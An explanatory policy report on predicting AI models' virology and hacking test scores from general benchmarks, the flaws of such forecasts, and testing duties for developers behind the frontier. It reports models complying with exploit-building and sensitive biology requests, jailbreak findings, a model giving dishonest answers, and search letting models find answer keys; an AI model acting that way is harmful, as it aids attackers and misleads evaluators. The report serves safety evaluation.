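When a developer publishes no test of a dangerous ability, outsiders can sometimes estimate the result from the model's scores on ordinary mathematics, science and programming tests. Developers usually publish those scores because they help sell the model. This works because models that are good at one kind of hard question tend to be good at others. The estimate gives a rough idea of how much a model knows about viruses or hacking, but it is almost no help in predicting whether the model would refuse to share that knowledge.

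### How the estimate works

The method has five steps:

1. Collect models that have both general benchmark scores and a score on the hazard test of interest, such as VCT or CyBench.
2. Reduce each model's general scores to one number for its overall ability.
3. Fit a curve that relates this number to the hazard score.
4. Read the undocumented model's hazard score off the curve, with an interval for the likely error.
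5. Check the method by predicting models whose hazard scores are known but which played no part in the fit.

The second step is awkward because developers don't all report the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. They assumed that every score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

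$$S = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here *S* is the model's score on one benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1. *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *a* sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and it differs between benchmarks. The constant *e* is about 2.718. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues gave one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Two models can be compared even if they were never scored on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

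The curve fits fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. But a single number doesn't predict every model's results well. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test.

### Dangerous knowledge follows general ability

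Public benchmarks can stand in for missing tests of pathogen knowledge only if that knowledge is closely related to general knowledge. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this relationship in *Safetywashing*. They scored the general ability of 26 chat models by averaging their results on 12 general benchmarks, weighted to separate the models as much as possible. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their rankings on various safety tests.

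More capable models tended to score higher on all three hazards in WMDP. The correlation was 87.5% for biology, 81.1% for chemistry and 86.0% for hacking. Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, which are meant to measure the same thing. A model's general scores therefore predict its WMDP ranking about as well as results on one of those mathematics sections predict results on the other.

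By contrast, resistance to three kinds of jailbreak attack correlated negatively with general ability (−28% to −43%), so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. A model's mathematics scores therefore can't show whether its safeguards work.

The models in that study are old, and most are small. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B was among the most capable. Developers have since become more likely to filter or suppress dangerous biology, which would weaken the correlation. Even when rankings correlate strongly, the percentage estimated for any one model may be inaccurate.

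### Predicting Grok 4's virology score

Grok 4 is a good test case because its VCT scores came out six weeks after its July 2025 release. The calculation below uses very few models, so it is an illustration rather than a measurement.

The general scores come from *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the formula above, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Where Epoch AI lists several settings for a model, the table uses the one with the most reasoning. Three of the VCT scores come from SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, and the other five come from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that collects results. The last column gives the score predicted for each model by a curve fitted to the other seven.

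| Model | General index | VCT, full test | Predicted from the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.4 | 19% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 133.6 | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 28% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.2 | 31% | 33% |
| o1 | 140.7 | 35% | 34% |
| o4-mini | 143.5 | 37% | 38% |
| o3 | 144.3 | 44% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.2 | 38% | 43% |

To fit the curve, a forecaster can convert each VCT score to log-odds (the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong) and draw the best straight line through the points. This gives a slope of 0.052 and a difficulty of 152.9 for VCT. Grok 4's general index is 145.9, so its predicted score is

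$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.052 \times (145.9 - 152.9)}} \approx 0.41$$

The 90% prediction interval runs from 31% to 52%. A much cruder method, which assumes Grok 4 would match o3's score on VCT, gives nearly the same answer. Ho and colleagues estimated that the two models were equally capable, both at 2.51 on their scale, and o3 scored 44%.

xAI's own figures were 60% for the API version and 71% for the web version. The prediction was too low by 19 and 30 points, and both results are outside the interval.

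The prediction may have been closer than it looks, because xAI used only the questions without images. SecureBio's original test had 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 without, and the prediction covers all of them. If the API version got 60% of the text-only questions right, it would have matched the predicted 41% overall by getting about 32% of the image questions right. The web version would have needed 27%. Nobody has published Grok 4's score on the image questions, so it's impossible to tell how far off the prediction was.

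Removing the images may help some models much more than others, though the evidence is limited. DeepSeek-R1 works only with text, so the 38.6% that eWeek reports for it presumably covers only the text questions, which is why it isn't in the table. That score is higher than the 32% the curve predicts for the model. But *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* found that o3 did twice as well as virologists on the text questions, which would be about 44%, the same as its score on the full test.

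Chance also affects scores on so few questions. A score of 60% on 101 questions is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 69%.

The prediction would still have been useful in July 2025. Even the bottom of its interval, 31%, is well above the 22.1% that expert virologists average. With the prediction, an official who otherwise knew only that Grok 4 answered dangerous questions would have had good reason to think that it also knew a lot of virology, which xAI's card later confirmed.

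This is a reconstruction, and a forecaster that month would not have had exactly these numbers. Epoch AI's fit includes models released up to September 2025, which slightly affects every model's index. The VCT researchers also published their results in April, before Google released the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro whose index appears in the table.

### How accurate the curve is

Across the eight models in the table, predictions from the general index were off by 4.3 percentage points on average and by nine at most. Using the average of the other seven models as the prediction for each one would have been off by 6.1 points. The index therefore helps only a little, mostly because the models are fairly similar. It would help more in a set that ranged from very weak models to very strong ones.

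Two later models allow a stricter check, since their scores didn't exist in July 2025. The curve predicts 35% for Claude Opus 4.1, and TakeoverBench lists 43%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the curve predicts 37% and the listed score is 40%. Both scores are above the prediction but within their intervals. Newer models may be better at virology than their general scores suggest, but two models from one company are weak evidence of that.

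### An estimate for Mistral Medium 3

Mistral published no risk results for Medium 3, but Epoch AI gives the model a general index of 134.3. As another illustration, the same curve predicts a VCT score of 27% at that index, with a 90% interval from 20% to 36%.

If the curve's assumptions hold, Medium 3 has about a nine in ten chance of scoring higher than the average virologist. Its most likely score is close to GPT-4.5's and far below o3's, so it probably added little to the risk from models that people could already use in May 2025. But Mistral could have replaced this 16-point range with an actual score by running 322 questions.

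The curve shouldn't be used for Mistral Large 4, which came out in October 2026, because the strongest model in the fit dates from mid-2025. Any estimate would depend on how the curve continues beyond the data. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation (2026)* tested this problem in science, mathematics, programming and hacking. Nearly every prediction method made larger errors the further the target model was beyond the strongest reference model.

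The exception was a method that compares models' written answers in pairs rather than relying on scores. Two models may both get nearly every question right on an old test even though one reasons better. The method's error didn't grow noticeably with distance, and it did best in programming and hacking. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts weakened the signal considerably, so the method would work less well on a service that shows only the final answer.

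### How the estimate goes wrong

Tests with similar names can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card (2025)* reports results on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio that include images. The average human scores 40% on them, nearly double the expert average on VCT. OpenAI also rewrote ProtocolQA's 108 multiple-choice questions as open-ended questions. The median expert scored 42% on that version, while experts scored 79% on the multiple-choice one. A forecast that put both kinds of result on one curve would be meaningless.

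Search tools can raise a score without any change in the model. When OpenAI allowed browsing, it blocked certain websites, used a classifier to look for cheating, and had people review every flagged case. Without such checks, a model may find the answer key. Search may explain some of the roughly 11-question gap between Grok 4's web and API versions on VCT. General benchmark scores can have the same problem, so a forecaster needs to know which tools were on in both sets of tests, but model cards often omit this.

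One number does not describe a model that has had specialised training. Reflection AI tested its Beam model and 12 other open-weight models on several sets of biology questions. Kimi K3 led the group on general molecular biology with 59.3%, while Beam came eighth with 48.5%. On the text-only part of a newer version of VCT, Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3 about 50%. Beam's 11-point deficit in general biology had disappeared in virology, a neighbouring subject. Luck could account for part of the change, since there were only 107 virology questions. Even so, a forecaster using mathematics and programming scores should expect errors at least as large.

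Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a partial remedy. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed, then re-estimates a model's capability using only tests from one field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is better at mathematics than at other fields. The method needs at least two test results in the field, so forecasters can't use it for biology when a developer publishes no biology results.

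Developers can also remove knowledge deliberately. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a method called unlearning that lowered models' WMDP scores while leaving most of their general ability intact. The curve would overestimate such a model. But a low score after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is permanently gone, so the developer's own WMDP result could lead readers to underestimate the model.

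A model that has seen test questions or close copies during training will tend to score too high on them. If this contamination affects the general benchmarks, the model's predicted hazard score will be too high as well. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, which would tend to make these models look stronger than they are.

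Saturated tests cause a different error, because near the top of the S-shaped curve a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in score. Amazon's Nova Pro and xAI's Grok 4 scored 82% and 87% on WMDP's biology questions, but 15% and 60% on VCT (text only, in Grok's case). Someone could therefore predict a model's WMDP score almost exactly and still learn very little about its ability. Hacking tests also saturate quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Mistral's 93% on CyBench leaves only three challenges unsolved.

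New benchmarks have the reverse problem. If nearly every model fails a test, the results give little information about how quickly scores will rise, and Ho and colleagues think their method makes such tests look harder than they are. Overestimating the difficulty would make predictions too low, which is more dangerous than predicting too high.

Finally, the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. Epoch AI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an index of 142.5 with a large allowance for reasoning and 138.1 without one. On the VCT curve above, the lower index reduces the prediction from 37% to 32%. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* found that built-in extended reasoning usually improved biology scores, while prompts asking the model to think step by step made little difference.

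Small mistakes in the test software can also distort results. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the scoring program treat clear answers as missing. Reflection AI noticed this and removed the sign before scoring. A tester who missed it would have understated what those models knew.

### Hacking is harder to predict from general scores

General indexes contain very little evidence about hacking. Only one of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, CyBench, tests hacking. Epoch AI had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to build a separate hacking index.

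Using the general index to predict a model's CyBench score is also slightly circular if the model already has one, because that score helped set the index. This makes the index look better at predicting CyBench than it is. A fair check would first remove the model's CyBench result from the index.

Even a dedicated hacking index covers only part of an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen benchmarks and notes that most of them measure how well a model builds an exploit, the input or program that takes advantage of a flaw. An attacker also has to find the flaw. A model could be ordinary at one of these tasks and exceptional at the other, and an index based mainly on exploits wouldn't show the difference.

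For Amazon's Ergo, outsiders therefore can't turn the published programming scores into a reliable CyBench percentage.

### What a benchmark score can't replace

Even a perfect prediction of a model's VCT score would only be a prediction of performance on a written test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes a strong result on such tests as "highly ambiguous". SecureBio makes a similar point about its own test, which covers routine laboratory methods and doesn't measure how hazardous a model is.

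Public benchmarks don't measure uplift, which is how much a model helps a person carry out a task. The person still has to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and do the work by hand. Language models gave novices no clear benefit in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but a large one in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues. Nobody could have predicted both results from the models' benchmark scores alone.

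Safeguards are just as hard to infer from public benchmarks. Grok 4 and o3 had the same estimated capability, but that estimate doesn't cover their filters, system prompts or monitoring. Even a model's refusals may be a poor guide to what it produces. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a test called SPIKE-Bench, in which refusal behaviour poorly predicted the risk scores of the protein sequences that models generated.

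Short questions also don't show how a model behaves when it works alone for hours. Over a long task, it may lose track of the goal, recover from errors, or break a rule it would respect in conversation. *ABC-Bench* recommends giving models tools and choosing tasks that together cover the steps on a path to harm. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses cyber ranges, which are practice networks for long attacks. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges, which the version tested earlier had not done. The institute still calls such tests an imperfect measure of real-world impact.

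Because of these gaps, an estimate can't justify a release by itself. If the whole interval is far below the level of concern, the estimate offers some reassurance about capability. If the interval reaches that level, as Medium 3's does for expert performance on VCT, the estimate is a reason to test the model.

### Testing the model directly

Outsiders can sometimes run a hazard test themselves instead of estimating the result, either through a company's API or, for an open-weight model, on their own computers. SecureBio did this for several leading models when it published VCT in April 2025. It now maintains a public dashboard with more than a dozen measures of biology ability and safeguards, covering models from nine companies over more than three years. It runs every model in the same way, which removes many of the differences that make model cards hard to compare.

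The dashboard also has a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several biology tests using Epoch AI's method. The index is a better starting point for predicting a virology score than mathematics or programming scores are, but SecureBio has to run some biology tests on a model before it can calculate the index. The announcement of the dashboard doesn't name the nine companies.

Academic and commercial groups have done similar work. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* tested 27 models from the major developers on eight sets of questions, ten times each. Ren and colleagues ran WMDP on Mistral's open-weight models in 2024, when Mistral had published no such results. An early version of *ABC-Bench* included Grok 3, which xAI had released without a dangerous capability report. Reflection AI's comparison is the most useful recent example for open-weight models, but none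 of the 12 rival models in it came from Mistral or Amazon.

A serious weakness of API testing is that outsiders usually can't switch off a company's filters, so refusals can lower the score. On one set of advanced biology questions, Reflection AI found that Beam refused 4.9% of the time. It scored 37.9% with refusals counted as wrong and 39.8% with them left out. That difference is small, but if a model refused half the questions, its score would be a poor measure of ability. Leaving out refusals doesn't fully solve the problem, because the questions a model refuses may be harder or easier than the rest.

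Open weights give testers more control. *The Safety Gap Toolkit (2025)* measures dangerous knowledge with WMDP by checking which of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. WMDP's questions are also harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The toolkit tests compliance with dangerous requests separately.

Testers still need access to a benchmark's questions to run it. WMDP is public, so anyone can run it, but a developer can also train on it. The most informative virology questions, those in VCT, are less widely available. According to TakeoverBench, Anthropic has described VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Restricting access helps prevent contamination, but an independent tester may need SecureBio's cooperation.

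Direct testing is now the obvious choice for Ergo and Mistral Large 4. Both have downloadable weights, and neither seems to have a published VCT score. A group with access to the questions and enough computing power could test them without help from Amazon or Mistral. It could also run the text and image questions separately if the model accepts images, and avoid the remaining uncertainty about Grok 4's result.

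## Whether developers behind the frontier need the same tests

Amazon and Mistral could reasonably argue that Ergo and Large 4 don't need testing for dangerous abilities because stronger models, whose developers publish test results, are already on the market. This is a good argument against making every developer run large studies with human participants, but a poor one for publishing nothing, because a developer has to test its model to know how little it adds to existing risk.

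### The case for testing less

Several large developers already judge a model by the risk it adds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft compares its models with what people can already use, including open-weight models, and Meta asks whether a model enables an outcome that nobody could achieve before.

Ergo fits this argument well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives it 323 points on a general index of ability, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights had been public since 4 November. Someone who wanted a model without working safeguards could already download a stronger one, at least by this general measure.

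The leaders' findings can also apply to weaker models, but only when the findings are reassuring. If a stronger model gives novices no useful help with a virus, a weaker one probably gives none either. If the stronger model does help, the weaker model's developer has to test it to find out whether it does too. In biology, the leaders' findings stopped being reassuring in mid-2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their newest models would help a novice.

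Cost is the most practical objection. A start-up can't easily repeat a laboratory trial with novices or recruit 800 people, as Amazon's contractor did. Automated tests are far cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one attempt at a simulated attack on a company network at about $46 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Building the simulated network probably costs much more, but one institute can build it and use it to test every developer's models.

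Amazon tested Nova Premier when that model was well behind the leaders, so a trailing developer can do this work.

### The case for testing anyway

A comparison with the best closed model doesn't account for safeguards, which often prevent attackers from using that model's full capabilities. FAR.AI estimates that jailbreaking the best-defended models costs over 200 times as much as jailbreaking Grok 4.5. A model six months behind the leaders may therefore be the most capable one that an attacker can get to help.

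GLM-5.2 may have been such a model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. The model also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models in the comparison, although CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate. Z.ai had published no results on hacking or safeguards.

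Other testers found much the same. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, the next leading open-weight model, also helped with offensive hacking without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

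A harmful ability also stays harmful when a second company's model acquires it. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* describes how GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Closed models were well ahead of GLM-5.3 at hacking, but that did not protect people running those releases.

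AISI points out that developers cannot take back model weights once they release them. A developer behind the frontier that releases its weights therefore has more reason to finish its tests before release than a frontier developer that keeps its weights private.

A model can be close behind the frontier in one subject and far behind in another. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.8 on graduate-level science questions, by 91.4% to 90.9%. On a test of building exploits for the Chrome browser's code engine, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with Claude's 38.1%. Its science score alone would have overstated its hacking ability. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with a model from December 2025 overall but with one from February 2026 at hacking, so the overall rating alone would have understated that ability.

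The argument about added risk also depends on measurement. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. A developer that hasn't tested its own model can't confirm that lowering its safeguards would meet this risk condition.

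### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on when a developer can do less. A signatory has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model it has chosen. The signatory compares the models separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for lighter duties on hacking but not on CBRN weapons.

The text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets three conditions for the reference model:

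1. It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, it has gone through the full risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
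3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks of both general ability and the dangerous ability. The developer may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
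3. There is no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable ground to think the risk is materially higher.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know about either model.

If a model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators before release, give them access afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. It still has to run the benchmarks and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies using the rule. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or carry out the duties it skipped.

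This rule helps developers behind the frontier less than it seems to. Mistral doesn't have the weights of Claude or GPT, so it would struggle to show that it knows either well enough to use it as a reference. In practice, most companies will have to use their own earlier models.

However, the cutoff date in the first condition is lenient. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, one day before the chapter came out. If people in the EU could use it that day, it met the first condition without any assessment. So did Amazon's Nova Premier and Mistral Medium 3, if they were on sale there. xAI would have had more trouble meeting the third condition, because the UK institute found that Grok 4 without safeguards might help non-experts make weapons.

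Grok Code Fast 1 shows how the rule might work, and the result seems sensible. The model was weaker than Grok 4 on every test of dangerous ability, so if Grok 4 had been an accepted reference, xAI could have argued for lighter duties on biology and hacking. xAI could hardly have argued this for loss of control, because the model gave dishonest answers much more often than Grok 4 on MASK.

Nova 2 Lite is a more worrying case. Its biology and chemistry scores were close enough to Nova Premier's that Amazon could perhaps have claimed the exemption for CBRN weapons and skipped the outside study that found uplift in planning radiological attacks. None of Amazon's benchmarks covered radiological weapons.

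The Code separately exempts a model from its security duties, which guard against theft, if the model is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This is reasonable because a thief would gain little, but a model with lower general scores could still be better at something dangerous.

### How far behind the followers are

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score. Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon released it on 1 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on release and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

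Estimates of the lag differ for other subjects. On hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and finds a longer lag on those with private questions. Developers may have tuned their models for the public benchmarks.

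| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| Raschka, Ergo | General ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
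| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The sources disagree on whether open-weight models are further behind the frontier at hacking than in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest they are, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. Most of these figures also describe the best open-weight model at the time, and a typical follower will be further behind.

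The trend is also uncertain. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so that gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the average lag on general ability was three months, slightly less than its newer figure. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, the gap would close in about eleven months, but such rates rarely hold for long.

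### When a follower reaches the same level

If the leading developers reach a level of ability at time *T*, a developer *L* months behind reaches it at *T* + *L*. In biology, *T* falls in mid-2025. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, and OpenAI did so with its agent on 17 July. Both companies acted as a precaution, so these dates mark when they could no longer rule out that their models could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, although they hadn't shown that the models could.

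| Lag | Counting from Anthropic's date | Counting from OpenAI's date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | August 2025 | October 2025 |
| 4 months | September 2025 | November 2025 |
| 6 months | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| 10 months | March 2026 | May 2026 |

Even with the longest lag, the best open-weight models would have reached this level by May 2026, more than six months before Ergo came out. On Raschka's index, Ergo matches a closed model from June 2026, so its general ability is about a year past the point at which Anthropic and OpenAI added their biology safeguards.

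Ergo may still be weak at virology. Nova 2 Lite scored 29% on VCT in December 2025, below the 34% of a Claude model from October 2024, so Amazon was more than a year behind on virology if the two tests were comparable. A lag of 13 months would put the crossing between June and August 2026, before Ergo, but Amazon's true lag could be longer. The calculation is a strong reason for Amazon to test Ergo, but it can't establish how Ergo would score.

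The timing is closer for hacking. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Six or seven months later is October or November, around the time Mistral released the weights of Large 4. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model matched the top closed models of six or seven months before, which means late March to late April. An error of a few weeks in *L* could therefore change the estimate of whether open-weight models had already made that jump. AISI warns that past lags don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump at all.

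*T* + *L* also works only if the threshold is fixed. If the threshold is measured against a rising baseline, as Amazon's is for CBRN weapons, a company that always stays a few months behind might never reach it, however dangerous its models become. The Frontier Model Forum adds that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for every other developer.

### Whether xAI is still behind

xAI has a weak claim to lighter treatment as a follower. Its 2026 cards claim results level with or better than leading models' on several tests, including CyberGym and xAI's internal set of AI research tasks.

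xAI chose these comparisons, and even in its own CyberGym chart Grok 4.5 came third of six. It is probably fair to place xAI close behind the leaders on most things. But with a lag of only a few weeks, other companies' results would hardly have time to appear before xAI's release, and defenders would have little time to prepare.

xAI showed no sign of being behind in virology. Grok 4 far outscored virologists on VCT and came out less than two months after Anthropic activated its safeguards. The UK institute judged Grok 4's risk similar to that of other frontier models. If xAI wants credit for matching the leading developers' capabilities, it should expect people to ask for the corresponding tests.

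### Cheaper ways to test

The Code already includes a form of screening. Developers run light, mostly automated tests at points they choose in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or a wider release, and run fuller tests if the results are worrying. A small company could manage this, since VCT has only 322 questions. Screening would miss dangers that no benchmark covers. The radiological finding on Nova 2 Lite, for example, did not come from a benchmark. Developers would also need to publish the score that triggers fuller tests, because otherwise they could decide afterwards that a result wasn't worrying enough.

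Sharing evaluators would spread the cost of testing across developers. The Code encourages companies to share test methods and equipment, and says the AI Office may help small firms with outside evaluations. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

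Public institutes have limited time, though, and AISI chose to test open-weight models that might lead in hacking. A model in third or fourth place could go untested. Testing may also come too late. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated three weeks after the weights were released. Even evaluators with good access can't always publish what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions.

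European and Californian law use training compute to decide which developers have duties, a simple test that may miss capable models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), as saying in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations, the level above which California's law applies. A commenter pointed out that the strongest models may still have used more. Developers behind the frontier can stay below such a threshold more easily, because they train later and can use more efficient methods to reach the same capability.

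The European threshold is lower and may soon cover too many models, as the Code's chairs warned. They want the Commission to explore thresholds based partly on capability and to state that the heaviest duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Limiting the duties this way would relieve small companies, but it would also release a developer behind the frontier from them just as its model reached a level that had worried the leading developers a few months earlier.

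Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, is one possible measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that leading companies use it to set common limits, as Kaplan explains. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in hacking ability.

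Duties could also depend on the number of users, which the Code lists among the sources of risk. That makes sense for manipulation, where harm grows with the audience, but much less for weapons, where one capable attacker is enough to cause harm. Also, nobody can count the people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

A reasonable compromise would be to require every developer of a capable general model to run the cheap tests with safeguards off and publish the scores by release. Only a model that scored above a threshold announced beforehand would need testing by outside experts or a study with human participants. Developers of open-weight models would have to finish those fuller tests before releasing the weights.
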